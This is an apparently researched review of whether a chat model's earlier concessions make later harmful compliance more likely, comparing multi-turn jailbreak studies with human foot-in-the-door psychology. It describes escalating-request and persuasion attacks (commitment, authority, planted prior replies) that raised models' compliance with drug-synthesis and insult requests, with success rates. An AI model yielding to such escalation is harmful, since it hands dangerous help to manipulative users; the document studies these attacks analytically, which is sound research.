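# Foot-in-the-door effects in language models: does an earlier concession make later harmful compliance more likely?

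## The question, and how a chat model reads its own earlier replies

In social psychology, the foot-in-the-door effect is people's tendency to agree more readily to a large request after agreeing to a smaller one. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar pattern. A model that refuses an objectionable request made on its own will sometimes grant it after a conversation that leads up to it in small steps. Researchers disagree about what causes this pattern in models.

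Suppose a user is writing a birthday speech for a brother-in-law and asks a chatbot for a gentle joke about the man's singing. The chatbot writes one. The user then asks for a sharper joke about his hair loss, and the chatbot writes that too. Finally, the user asks for a whole speech meant to humiliate him in front of the family. The chatbot writes it, though it might well have declined if that had been the first request.

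A series like this, with each request somewhat more objectionable than the last, is an escalating sequence. The final request is the target request, and a concession is a reply in which the model grants something smaller that it might have refused. The claim under test is that the model grants the target request more often because its earlier concessions are in the conversation and serve as a precedent.

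Compliance tends to rise as hostile conversations go on, but it is hard to show that the model's earlier concessions are the cause. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all in the opening turns to roughly 45 percent by the eleventh. The paper suggests that earlier concessions may make further compliance more likely, but adds that its results do not show the accumulated conversation to be the only cause. The user has also said a great deal by the eleventh turn, and any of it might have influenced the model. The cause matters for defence, because deleting or summarising the model's old replies should help if those replies are responsible, but will achieve little if the user's wording is.

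### What reaches the model at each turn

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, the software that turns a chat into such a text by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies into a single sequence of tokens. Role markers show where each turn starts and whose it is. The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new turn for the assistant (the model), and the model continues from there. The markers differ a good deal between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, though the roles are the same.

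When the user writes again, the software adds the new message to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. (An option now in testing lets Anthropic's servers store the history, which changes only who keeps the text.) So when the chatbot in the example comes to the humiliating speech, its only record of having agreed to the two jokes is the transcript, where they are labeled as the assistant's.

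This arrangement is convenient for experimenters because the model need not have written the text in an assistant turn. Anthropic tells programmers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. A planted reply is text that the model did not write but that appears in an assistant turn or is described to the model as its own. Models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject a "prefill", an unfinished final assistant message for the model to continue, but this restriction doesn't apply to earlier turns. A researcher can still run the same conversation twice, once with a concession in the history and once with something else in its place.

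Many current models write reasoning before they reply, which complicates this a little. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which the visible messages carry over between turns but the reasoning does not. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the reasoning can stay on Anthropic's newer models, but the service ties each block of it to every message before it. If a researcher edits an early reply, the service either drops the reasoning that followed the edit or rejects the request. The edited conversation may therefore lose later reasoning as well as the original reply, so a fair comparison on these models has to leave old reasoning out of both versions.

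### Refusals, judges and success rates

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training doesn't guarantee refusal. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) describes the behaviour of such models as highly sensitive to the rest of the conversation. A model also usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one try and grant it on the next.

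To measure these effects, researchers need a person, or more often another model, to judge whether each reply is compliance, partial compliance or refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) used two judge models for every reply, both from companies other than the maker of the model being tested. Jordan gave the judges only the final request and the reply, without the earlier conversation, and counted a request as granted only when both judges labelled it as granted.

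The attack success rate is the share of harmful target requests for which a judge decides that the model gave what the user asked for. It can vary greatly with the choice of judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one method at 96.0% with a simple check for stock refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a model that applied a detailed rubric. Many of the replies that passed the simple check neither refused nor answered the request, but just restated it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found something similar for an automated method named after the foot-in-the-door effect. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored 86.8% under the method's own judge and 17.6% when three judges all had to agree. A high published rate for escalating sequences may therefore be largely due to a lenient judge, whether or not earlier concessions affect later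 replies.

### Four versions of one conversation

Testing the claim requires several conversations that end with an identically worded target request and differ only in what comes before it.

| Version | What comes before the target request | What could explain a difference from the "after a concession" version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | The earlier reply, the topic, supplied content, extra tries |
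| After a concession | A smaller request and the reply that grants it | (the version under test) |
| Reply removed or replaced | The same smaller request, with a placeholder, other text or nothing as the reply | The earlier reply |
| After an unrelated exchange | A request on another subject and its answer | The earlier reply, the topic, supplied content |

The obvious comparison is between a target request made after a concession and the same request made directly. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, using 18,000 conversations with three reasoning models. Average compliance was 47% for the direct request and 83% when the model had first granted an easier, related one. This large difference shows that the sequence raises compliance, but not that the concession is the reason, because the two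 versions also differ in other ways.

One rival cause is the topic. The conversation is already about the subject when the target request arrives, so the request may look like a natural next question. Another is supplied content, meaning material in the earlier turns that an answer to the target can reuse. In the birthday case, the user has already described the singing and the hair loss, which can make up a good part of the speech. Changing the user's words alone can greatly change a model's answers. *DailySafe*, a benchmark of everyday safety questions, includes an experiment that changes a single earlier user message and keeps the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies the same. In one case, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. According to *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 went along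 with the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the risk was present and in 73.3% when the edited message had removed it. The model was right to change its answer, but the result shows why an experiment that varies the user's words along with the model's replies cannot separate their effects.

The number of tries is another possible explanation for an apparent foot-in-the-door effect. A questioner who can rephrase or start again after a refusal gets many chances, while a direct request often gets one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries, even though the model is no more willing on the last try than on the first. Selection on granted replies, which means keeping only the conversations or turns in which the model agreed, creates a similar problem. The remaining history shows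 no refusals, and the conversations in it may be the ones where the model was inclined to agree anyway.

Placing an unrelated exchange before the target request controls for the possibility that any earlier conversation makes the model more compliant. It does not control for the topic or the supplied content, and it is not a neutral baseline. Dai and Patel added ordinary, harmless exchanges to conversations that already held between 8 and 32 examples of an assistant granting harmful requests. Compliance with a further harmful request fell in two models, rose very slightly in another and did not clearly change in the fourth. If the unrelated exchange lowers compliance, the concession will look effective by comparison even when it has done nothing.

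A harmless exchange on the same topic can do this too. Jordan studied the reverse of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the user makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less. Each target request was a mild one, for an opinion on which institution of some kind deserves a particular criticism. As a control, Jordan first had each model answer a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution. This lowered compliance with the target request on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Using this control as the baseline instead of the direct request would have reversed the conclusion about the technique for five of the nine models. The result rules out the idea that any earlier "yes" makes the next one easier. It is not evidence against a precedent effect, because answering a factual question that no model was likely to refuse is not a concession. Jordan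 did not test an unrelated harmless exchange, and names it as the missing control.

In the remaining version, the researcher keeps every word from the user and changes only the model's earlier reply. Both conversations then have the same topic, the same information from the user, and one attempt at the later request. If the model's compliance with that request still differs, its own earlier reply caused the difference. This difference is called the precedent effect.

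The method works well on ordinary tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations with five models, so the models' own replies had slightly hindered them. The placeholder also shortened the conversations, which alone might have helped. To check this, they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply in a smaller set of 264 conversations. The gain was almost the same (0.068, against 0.069 for the short version).

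The average effect is small, but some individual effects are large. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most single replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a case where an earlier reply did harm. A user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the old reply was removed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case where earlier replies acted more like a precedent. Mistral-7B, a small open model, tended to keep treating a task as short of information at the last turn when its own replies were in the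 conversation, but answered when they were removed.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) compares two conversations that differ by a single token. The model receives a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with either "Yes" or "No" planted as its own answer, and then a different question about chess. Across 22 open-weight models, the planted answer shifted the next one, and nothing else in the text could have caused the shift.

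None of these experiments involves a harmful request, so they show only that a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones, and that researchers can measure by how much. If the method is applied to refusals, the result depends on what replaces the concession in the comparison. A planted refusal may itself lower compliance, so a gap between a planted concession and a planted refusal could arise because the concession raised compliance or because the refusal lowered it. Replaying recorded user messages also leaves out how a real user might adapt to a concession. A user who reads the reply before choosing the next request may get further that way, even if the concession itself doesn't make the model more likely to comply.

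Even a clean result would not show why the reply matters, because removing the reply removes both the model's agreement and any useful material in it. The two jokes about the brother-in-law might lead to the speech because the chatbot has already gone along with the user, or because the speech can use them. Self-consistency pressure, the supposed pull on a model to act in line with what it has already said or done in the conversation, is only one possible source of a precedent effect. It is unrelated to the "self-consistency" method of sampling several answers and taking the majority.

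Researchers have offered three explanations for the effect of escalating sequences. According to Meincke and colleagues, models have learned from human writing to follow through on commitments, so a model that has agreed once tends to keep agreeing. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on commitment, is that a model predicts the next stretch of text from all the text so far, and its earlier replies are evidence of how the assistant in this conversation answers. The third explanation attributes the effect to the user, whose framing makes the target request look acceptable and whose repeated attempts give it more chances to succeed. Compliance could then rise even if the model's own replies contributed nothing.

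## The foot-in-the-door effect in people

Meincke and colleagues' explanation assumes that granting a small request makes people more likely to grant a larger one, and that commitment is the reason. Sixty years of experiments suggest that the effect exists but is usually small. Researchers still dispute whether commitment causes it.

### The original experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller from a consumers' group telephoned housewives picked at random from the directory and asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. A control group received only this call, while the other women had also been called three days earlier.

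| What happened on the earlier call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| The caller asked them to answer a few questions about soap, then went through the questions | 52.8% |
| The caller asked the same favour, but put the questions off | 33.3% |
| The caller described the organisation and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22% |

A woman who has spoken to the caller before may trust him more the second time. To test this, the caller first spoke to some women only to tell them about the organisation. Familiarity had little effect, since these women did not comply significantly more often than the control group. Neither did the women for whom the caller postponed his questions.

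Only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit. Freedman and Fraser included the refusers in their percentages. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post that rereads the original paper, points out that the figures therefore understate compliance among the women who had said yes. Their rate must have been near 80% in the group that answered the questions. That 80% can't be fairly compared with the control group's 22%, because the control group also contains women who would have refused the soap questions. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem of selection on granted replies by counting everyone.

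In the better-known experiment, experimenters asked residents to keep a badly lettered road-safety sign, large enough to hide most of the house, in their front yard for seven to ten days. Two weeks earlier, other experimenters had asked most of these residents to do something small, either display a three-inch sign or sign a petition. The small sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

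| Small request two weeks earlier | Likeness to the large request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | Same subject, same kind of act | 76.0% of 25 people |
| Sign a safe-driving petition | Same subject, different act | 47.8% of 23 |
| Display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | Different subject, same kind of act | 47.6% of 21 |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | Different subject, different act | 47.4% of 19 |
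| None | | 16.7% of 24 |

The experimenters with the large sign did not know who had received which small request, and they behaved as though they had nothing to do with the earlier visitors. A wish to please a familiar person therefore can't explain the results. Likeness between the requests helped a good deal, but compliance was nearly three times the control rate even when both the subject and the kind of act had changed. (Every request did still concern some public good.)

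The groups were small, and the control figure of 16.7% is four people out of 24. Macmillan Learning notes that Freedman and Fraser also did not report how many residents granted the small request, and they again counted everyone, including those who refused it. The sign experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for a small favour, and it does not show how much that effect depended on residents saying yes.

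### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a much weaker effect than the sign experiment did. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) reports a correlation of 0.17, under the best conditions, between receiving a small request first and granting the large one. If about half of all participants comply, a correlation of 0.17 means roughly 58.5% agree after a small request and 41.5% without one. Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and the 76% group in the sign experiment to about 0.6. The rise Meincke and colleagues found in models is about twice the pooled human figure.

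Beaman and colleagues (1983), Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) and Burger (1999) also pooled the human studies. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, describe the effect sizes in such reviews as low and report that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. They repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003, the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it made no significant difference in either country.

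This poor result may be due to a drop in overall compliance between the two dates. If hardly anyone will let a group of strangers search their house, asking a few questions about soap first is unlikely to change many answers. Experiments with more ordinary favours have had better results. Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker for a cancer campaign, and the next day those residents gave more to the campaign than others did. Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) found a similar effect when a petition for a disabled people's social club came two weeks before a request for money. Nobody refused the sticker and almost everybody signed the petition, so selection is not a serious concern in either study. The effect is probably real, but it is modest and depends on the request.

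### Self-perception

The most common explanation of the effect comes from Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967, 1972). Bem proposed that people partly learn what they are like by watching what they do. Someone who isn't sure whether she enjoys running may judge by how often she goes. If she runs for an outside reason, such as a doctor's orders, and knows it, she learns little about her tastes from it. On this account, a person who grants a small favour without any obvious pressure concludes that she is the sort of person who does such things, and she is then more likely to agree to a larger request because it fits her new view of herself.

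Paying people for the small favour should therefore weaken the effect, because the money explains why they agreed. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested this by asking people for a five-minute telephone discussion about pedestrian safety, and two days later for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had done the discussion unpaid, 64.3% agreed to the interview, compared with 45% of people who had received no earlier request and 33.3% of those offered $1.50 for the discussion. Burger and Caldwell (2003) found a similar pattern when they paid people one dollar to sign a petition on homelessness. The paid signers also rated themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid ones, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in compliance.

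A good reason for the first favour seems to weaken the effect, as payment does. Uranowitz (1975) asked shoppers to watch a bag while he looked for something he had lost. Soon afterwards, a second experimenter dropped a parcel in front of them. Of the shoppers who had watched the bag while he looked for a dollar bill, 80% told her about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had watched it while he looked for his wallet and 35% of those he had not approached. Most people would do a small favour for a man who has lost his wallet, so doing it is weak evidence that someone is especially helpful.

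Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) tested the effect in children, reasoning that those under seven can't yet draw conclusions about themselves from their own behaviour. Giving up a toy coupon for poor children clearly affected whether ten- and eleven-year-olds later chose to do a dull task for sick children, but made no difference among five- and six-year-olds. This fits self-perception theory, but it also fits any other explanation that depends on reasoning younger children can't yet do.

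The theory's weak point is the change in self-view. Dillard (1990), in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, asked people to help address envelopes for an environmental organisation. One to three weeks later, those who had agreed were more favourable to environmental protection than a control group and more willing to spend several hours building a hiking trail. But Dillard measured attitudes in some participants and willingness in others, so the people whose attitudes had changed may not have been the ones willing to build the trail.

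Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-perception and compliance in the same people. Granting a small favour made participants rate themselves as more helpful, at least when it brought them approval. It also made participants more likely to grant a larger favour. But these effects occurred in largely different participants, and the self-ratings did not predict who would comply. Rittle (1981) had found that people who helped a child with a vending machine hardly changed their view of their own altruism, but became less worried that helping a stranger leads to trouble. Perhaps a small favour mostly teaches people that doing favours is little trouble.

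Dolinski (2009) raises a more basic problem with self-perception theory. People grant and refuse requests all day. If each answer changed how they saw themselves, their self-view would shift constantly, and one survey about soap could hardly affect what they did three days later. The theory seems to require that nothing else changes a participant's self-view between the small request and the large one. Dolinski suggests that people grant small favours without thinking, and draw a conclusion about themselves only when a harder request makes them think back.

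### Consistency and dissonance

In Robert Cialdini's account, people want to act consistently, so someone who remembers agreeing to a similar request feels some pressure to agree again, even if their view of themselves hasn't changed. The idea of self-consistency pressure in language models comes from this account, and it's what Meincke and colleagues mean by commitment. The account predicts that the effect will be strongest in people who care most about being consistent, and that reminding them of the earlier favour will strengthen it.

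Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) gave people a questionnaire on their preference for consistency. They later telephoned and asked them to answer 50 questions, in some cases right after a one-minute survey. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the short survey and 50% without it. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 71%. This is the predicted pattern, but a gap of 16 points between groups of about fifty people could easily be chance. The short survey also raised agreement among the consistent people only to about the rate at which the others agreed without it.

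Later studies found that the effect reverses in some people. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) drew participants' attention to how helpful they had just been. Those with a strong preference for consistency then showed the usual effect, but those with a weak preference became less willing to grant the larger request. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) also found a reversal in people without a clear and settled idea of who they are. An average over a whole population may therefore hide opposite effects in different groups.

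According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uneasy when they freely do something that conflicts with their views, and they usually relieve the feeling by changing their views to match what they did. A person who has granted a mildly objectionable request might decide that such things are not so bad, which would make the next request seem milder. The theory doesn't explain the sign experiment well, since few people feel uneasy about having supported safe driving. It fits concessions that people think they should have refused better, and those are the ones that matter in escalating sequences.

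The standard test of dissonance theory asks people to write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers tell some people they can decline and give others no real choice. The theory predicts that attitudes will shift more when people write the essay freely. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They found no significant difference in attitudes between the two groups. Both groups' attitudes did differ from those of people who had written a neutral essay, so writing against their own opinion had some effect.

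This is awkward for dissonance theory and for the self-perception and commitment explanations, which also give free choice a central role because a forced act reveals little about a person and does not bind her. The experiment measured attitudes rather than compliance with a further request, so it can't show how the foot-in-the-door effect works. But it gives some support to the idea that producing a statement can influence a person without any sense of commitment.

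Guéguen and colleagues (2013) found a similar hint in a street experiment. A young woman asked men to take home a 45-question survey on eating habits, and 30% agreed. She first asked other men eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house. When nearly everyone would answer "no" to the questions, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater, 60% of the men then took the survey. When the usual answer was "yes", more than 83% did. Consistency of principle can't explain this gap, because both groups had granted the same small favour and odd jobs have nothing to do with food. Repeating "yes" may have made it easier to say again. However, the experiment had no group whose questions called for an answer other than "yes" or "no", and Guéguen and colleagues reported only how many men accepted the survey, not how many completed it.

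Refusing a large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. Jordan tried this reversed technique, called door-in-the-face, on models. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) found that 50% of people agreed to take young offenders on a trip to the zoo after refusing to counsel them for two years, compared with 17% of those who heard only about the zoo. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues replicated the result in Germany (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*). If people only tried to match their previous answer, refusing the first request should have made them less likely to agree to the zoo trip. The usual explanation is reciprocity. The requester appears to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one too.

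### What strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect

The delay between the requests seems to matter little on average. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found no relation between delay and the strength of the effect, and Fern and colleagues found that the effect appears whether the same person or different people make the two requests. But the combination of delay and requester can matter. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a new one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. The technique backfired when the same person made the larger request immediately, probably because people felt taken advantage of. In the other three combinations, compliance was higher than in a control group.

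That exception is the human situation most like a chat with a language model, where one user makes one request after another. It doesn't always hold, however. Reingen (1978) raised donations to a heart charity by having students answer a few survey questions about it in the same conversation, and the telephone study by Cialdini and colleagues also made both requests in a single call. Guadagno and colleagues found that a strong preference for consistency can overcome the resistance that a short delay produces, if people have their earlier helpfulness in mind.

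In Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, 52.8% of people who carried out the small favour agreed to the larger request, compared with 33.3% of those who only agreed to do the favour. People don't need to succeed at the favour for the effect to occur. Dolinski (2000) had a man ask passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist, so the best they could do was say they didn't know. A hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes. Of those the man had stopped, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people he had not stopped. Nothing the passers-by told the man could have made watching the bag easier.

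The meta-analyses do not support self-perception theory's prediction that a bigger first favour should have a bigger effect because people infer more about themselves from granting it. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon did not find the predicted benefit of greater effort, and Beaman and colleagues found that the size of the first request made little difference. Payment matters more, and Zuckerman and colleagues' figures suggest that it can reverse the effect. The feeling of having done enough can also reverse it. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door effect with "slacktivism", in which a token gesture such as liking a post makes people less likely to give real help later.

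The purpose of the request may be the most important limit on comparisons with models. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic to work at all. Nearly all the evidence above concerns charity, public causes and help for strangers or researchers, where agreeing to more makes a person look better. Agreeing to harmful requests has the opposite effect. In some versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments (1974), the famous human case of escalating harm, most participants gave what they believed were electric shocks, increasing in small steps up to 450 volts. But in the standard procedure everyone went through the same steps, and no comparison group was asked to give 450 volts at the start, so the results can't show how much the earlier shocks contributed. Similarly, a successful escalating sequence can't show how much a model's earlier concessions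 contributed.

### What a similar effect in a model would look like

A model could also comply more after a concession because the concession produced material useful for the next request, or because the two requests share a topic. The sign experiment suggests a test that rules out both explanations. People who had signed a petition about California's beauty were still much more willing to accept a road-safety sign. If the chatbot in the birthday example behaves similarly, writing cruel jokes about the brother-in-law should make it somewhat more willing to grant an objectionable request on an unrelated topic, where the jokes are of no use.

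The reason for the concession should also matter. People were less willing to do more when an experimenter had paid them for a small favour. The nearest equivalent for a model is a concession that the developer's standing instructions explicitly required. If models behave like people here, such a concession should affect later replies less than one the model made without being told to. A model that merely continues the pattern of its earlier replies might treat the two alike, but the instructions are also part of the text and could change its answers on their own.

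Other human findings are less useful as tests. In people, performing a favour increased later compliance more than promising it did. A full reply from a model might well have more effect than a bare "yes, I can help with that", but it also contains more material to reuse, so the result would fit either account. Asking the model to describe itself is not much more useful. Self-perception theory predicts that its self-description will change after a concession and that the change will predict later compliance, but people failed that test in Gorassini and Olson's experiments, so failing it would not make a model less human-like.

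A very strong effect in models could even be evidence against the comparison with people. In a single chat, the same requester usually asks again at once, which sometimes makes the technique backfire in people. If a concession reliably produces a very large rise in a model's compliance under these conditions, the model is doing something that people do not reliably do. Experiments that apply the human theories directly to models have to allow for this possibility.

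Some parts of the human effect have no counterpart within a single conversation with a model. A two-week gap makes no difference to a model, because it runs only to answer each message and nothing else happens to it in between. Dolinski's freezer, though absurd as a picture of a person's life, describes a model between turns quite accurately. The model also needs no memory of its concession while the transcript contains it, but the concession is gone once the user opens a new conversation without the old transcript. Freedman and Fraser's residents, by contrast, still showed the effect two weeks later, when the stranger at the door never mentioned the first request.

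## The view that models respond to commitment as people do

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, describe language models as "parahuman". They mean that the models lack human biology and experience but behave as if, for example, they felt shame or wanted to fit in. On this view, a model that grants a worse request after a milder one is behaving as people do because it learned from them.

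### Why a model might act on its commitments

The argument begins with the first of the two main stages of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. In that writing, people defer to experts, return favours and follow through on what they have agreed to. When someone thanks them for past support and asks for more, they often give it. A model that has learned these patterns should give "yes" a higher probability when a conversation contains the same cues. Meincke and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would grant an objectionable request more often if it had first done something small and related.

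In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give answers like those rated highly. Raters tend to prefer polite, helpful and cooperative answers. According to Meincke and colleagues, this teaches the model to behave as socially competent people do, including, unintentionally, by giving in to social pressure.

The argument has several strengths. It doesn't require the model to feel anything, and it would explain why models from different companies respond to the same appeals. It also fits the way models react to obvious manipulation, since people too resist tactics they recognise. The reasoning of some newer models mentioned that the user was flattering them, and Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic.

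Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. One would expect this of a system that learned its habits from human writing, but their own results from 2025 don't fit the claim about AI surveys well. In those tests, the user told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that either 8% or 92% of language models had complied with similar requests. The higher figure raised compliance with a drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%.

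Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, had already applied self-perception theory to models, apparently for the first time. They argue that a model which grants a small request comes to see itself as cooperative, so refusing the next would conflict with its own behaviour. They built an automated method on this idea and tried it on eight models with 60 harmful questions. It succeeded 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 0% to 15% for direct requests, depending on the model. On the two Claude models tested, it succeeded on 68.3% and 83.3% of the questions, while two rival automated methods never succeeded.

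These high rates provide little evidence about self-perception. When a model refuses, the method divides the request into smaller ones and tries again, keeping only the granted turns in the conversation. The extra tries, the new framing or the retention of only granted replies could each account for much of the success. Wang and colleagues did not remove or replace any granted reply to test its effect, or check whether the model's view of itself had changed.

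### The first experiments, on GPT-4o mini

In a 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues compared matched conversations instead of searching for any approach that worked. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to help make a restricted drug. For each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a treatment that used the principle and a control that omitted or neutralised it. They ran each combination of request, principle and condition 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations, and used a model to judge whether each reply complied.

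Compliance averaged 33.3% in the controls and 72.0% in the treatments. Commitment gave the most extreme results. Compliance with the insult request rose from 18.8% to 100% when the model had first given a milder insult, and compliance with the drug request rose from 0.7% to 100% when it had first explained how to make a harmless substance. In 70,000 further conversations, with three other insults and two other drugs, the principles raised compliance by only 28 percentage points on average, but commitment was still the most reliable principle.

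The principles worked much less well on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company. In 12 of the 49 combinations of principle and request, the model always complied in the control, so compliance could not rise. In another 10, it never complied with or without the principle. Meincke and colleagues excluded these 22 combinations and report that compliance rose from 23% to 33% in the remaining 27. Because compliance did not rise in any of the excluded combinations, the average rise across all 49 was at most about 6 points.

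### The 2026 study

Meincke and colleagues' study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, is larger and more careful. It tested three models that reason before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every target request asked for help with making a regulated substance. The researchers took candidate substances from US government lists rather than choosing them by hand, sorted them into categories and tested each one in a pilot. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, excluding any for which the models always refused or always complied.

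This selection makes the experiment sensitive, because compliance could rise or fall. But the results cover only borderline requests, so they can't show how an earlier concession affects a request that these models refuse every time.

Meincke and colleagues tested three models on six substances and seven principles, with a control and a treatment version of each prompt. They ran each of the 252 combinations 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Average compliance was 35.3% in the controls and 51.3% in the treatments. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of these rises were statistically significant.

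| Principle | How the treatment differs from the control | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user claims to have taken more trouble over a gift of notes | 24% | 31% |
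| Scarcity | The system is supposedly about to restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | The user says that other students often ask | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the overall rise. Without it, the average would go from roughly 34% to 46%.

The overall rise of 16 points is much smaller than the rise of almost 40 points in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the older study's smaller model, which did not reason before answering, and to its easier request for an insult. The second reason doesn't fit their figures, because in 2025 the principles raised compliance by nearly the same amount for the insult (39 points) as for the drug (38 points).

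Newer models often give a hedged answer where an older one would have agreed or refused, so the 2026 study used three grades of compliance. A reply counted as partial compliance if it described some of the procedure but withheld key details such as quantities, and as full compliance if it included them. A model graded the replies. Two people independently rated a sample (70 conversations, according to Dolan), and their ratings correlated fairly well with the model's, at about 0.73, though the sample was small.

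The published percentages appear to count partial compliance as compliance. Dolan describes the models as having complied "in some capacity", and Jordan, citing the commitment result for one model, calls the measure "not-refused". If so, the 83% for commitment may include conversations in which a model gave incomplete instructions, and part of the rise may come from models giving vague, incomplete answers instead of refusing. The percentages would also miss any shift from partial to full answers, so they could understate or exaggerate the effect.

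The earlier exchange raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini, the model Jordan cites. Each model took part in the same number of conversations, so Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash must have averaged about 54% compliance with the direct request and 92% when an easier request came first. Compliance therefore rose more in at least one of them than in GPT-5 mini, so the commitment result doesn't depend on a single unusually pliable model.

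### What changes along with the commitment

For most of the principles, the treatment and control differ by a few words. For commitment, the control is the direct request, and the treatment adds an earlier exchange in which the user asks for something easier on a related subject and the model answers in full. The precedent, the topic and the supplied content therefore all change at once, which makes this the least controlled comparison in the study, and it also produced the largest effect.

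The design does rule out some explanations that remain possible for Wang and colleagues' results. The user makes the target request only once, so repeated attempts cannot explain the rise. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted, meaning that the researchers fixed the model's first reply in advance. If so, they would not have needed to discard conversations in which the model refused the easier request, and that selection would not have biased the results.

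A scripted reply poses a problem for an explanation based on commitment, however, because the model has not agreed to anything and the transcript only makes it appear to have. This may make no difference for a model, since the transcript is its only record of its earlier replies anyway, but people in foot-in-the-door experiments actually decided to sign the petition or answer the questions about soap.

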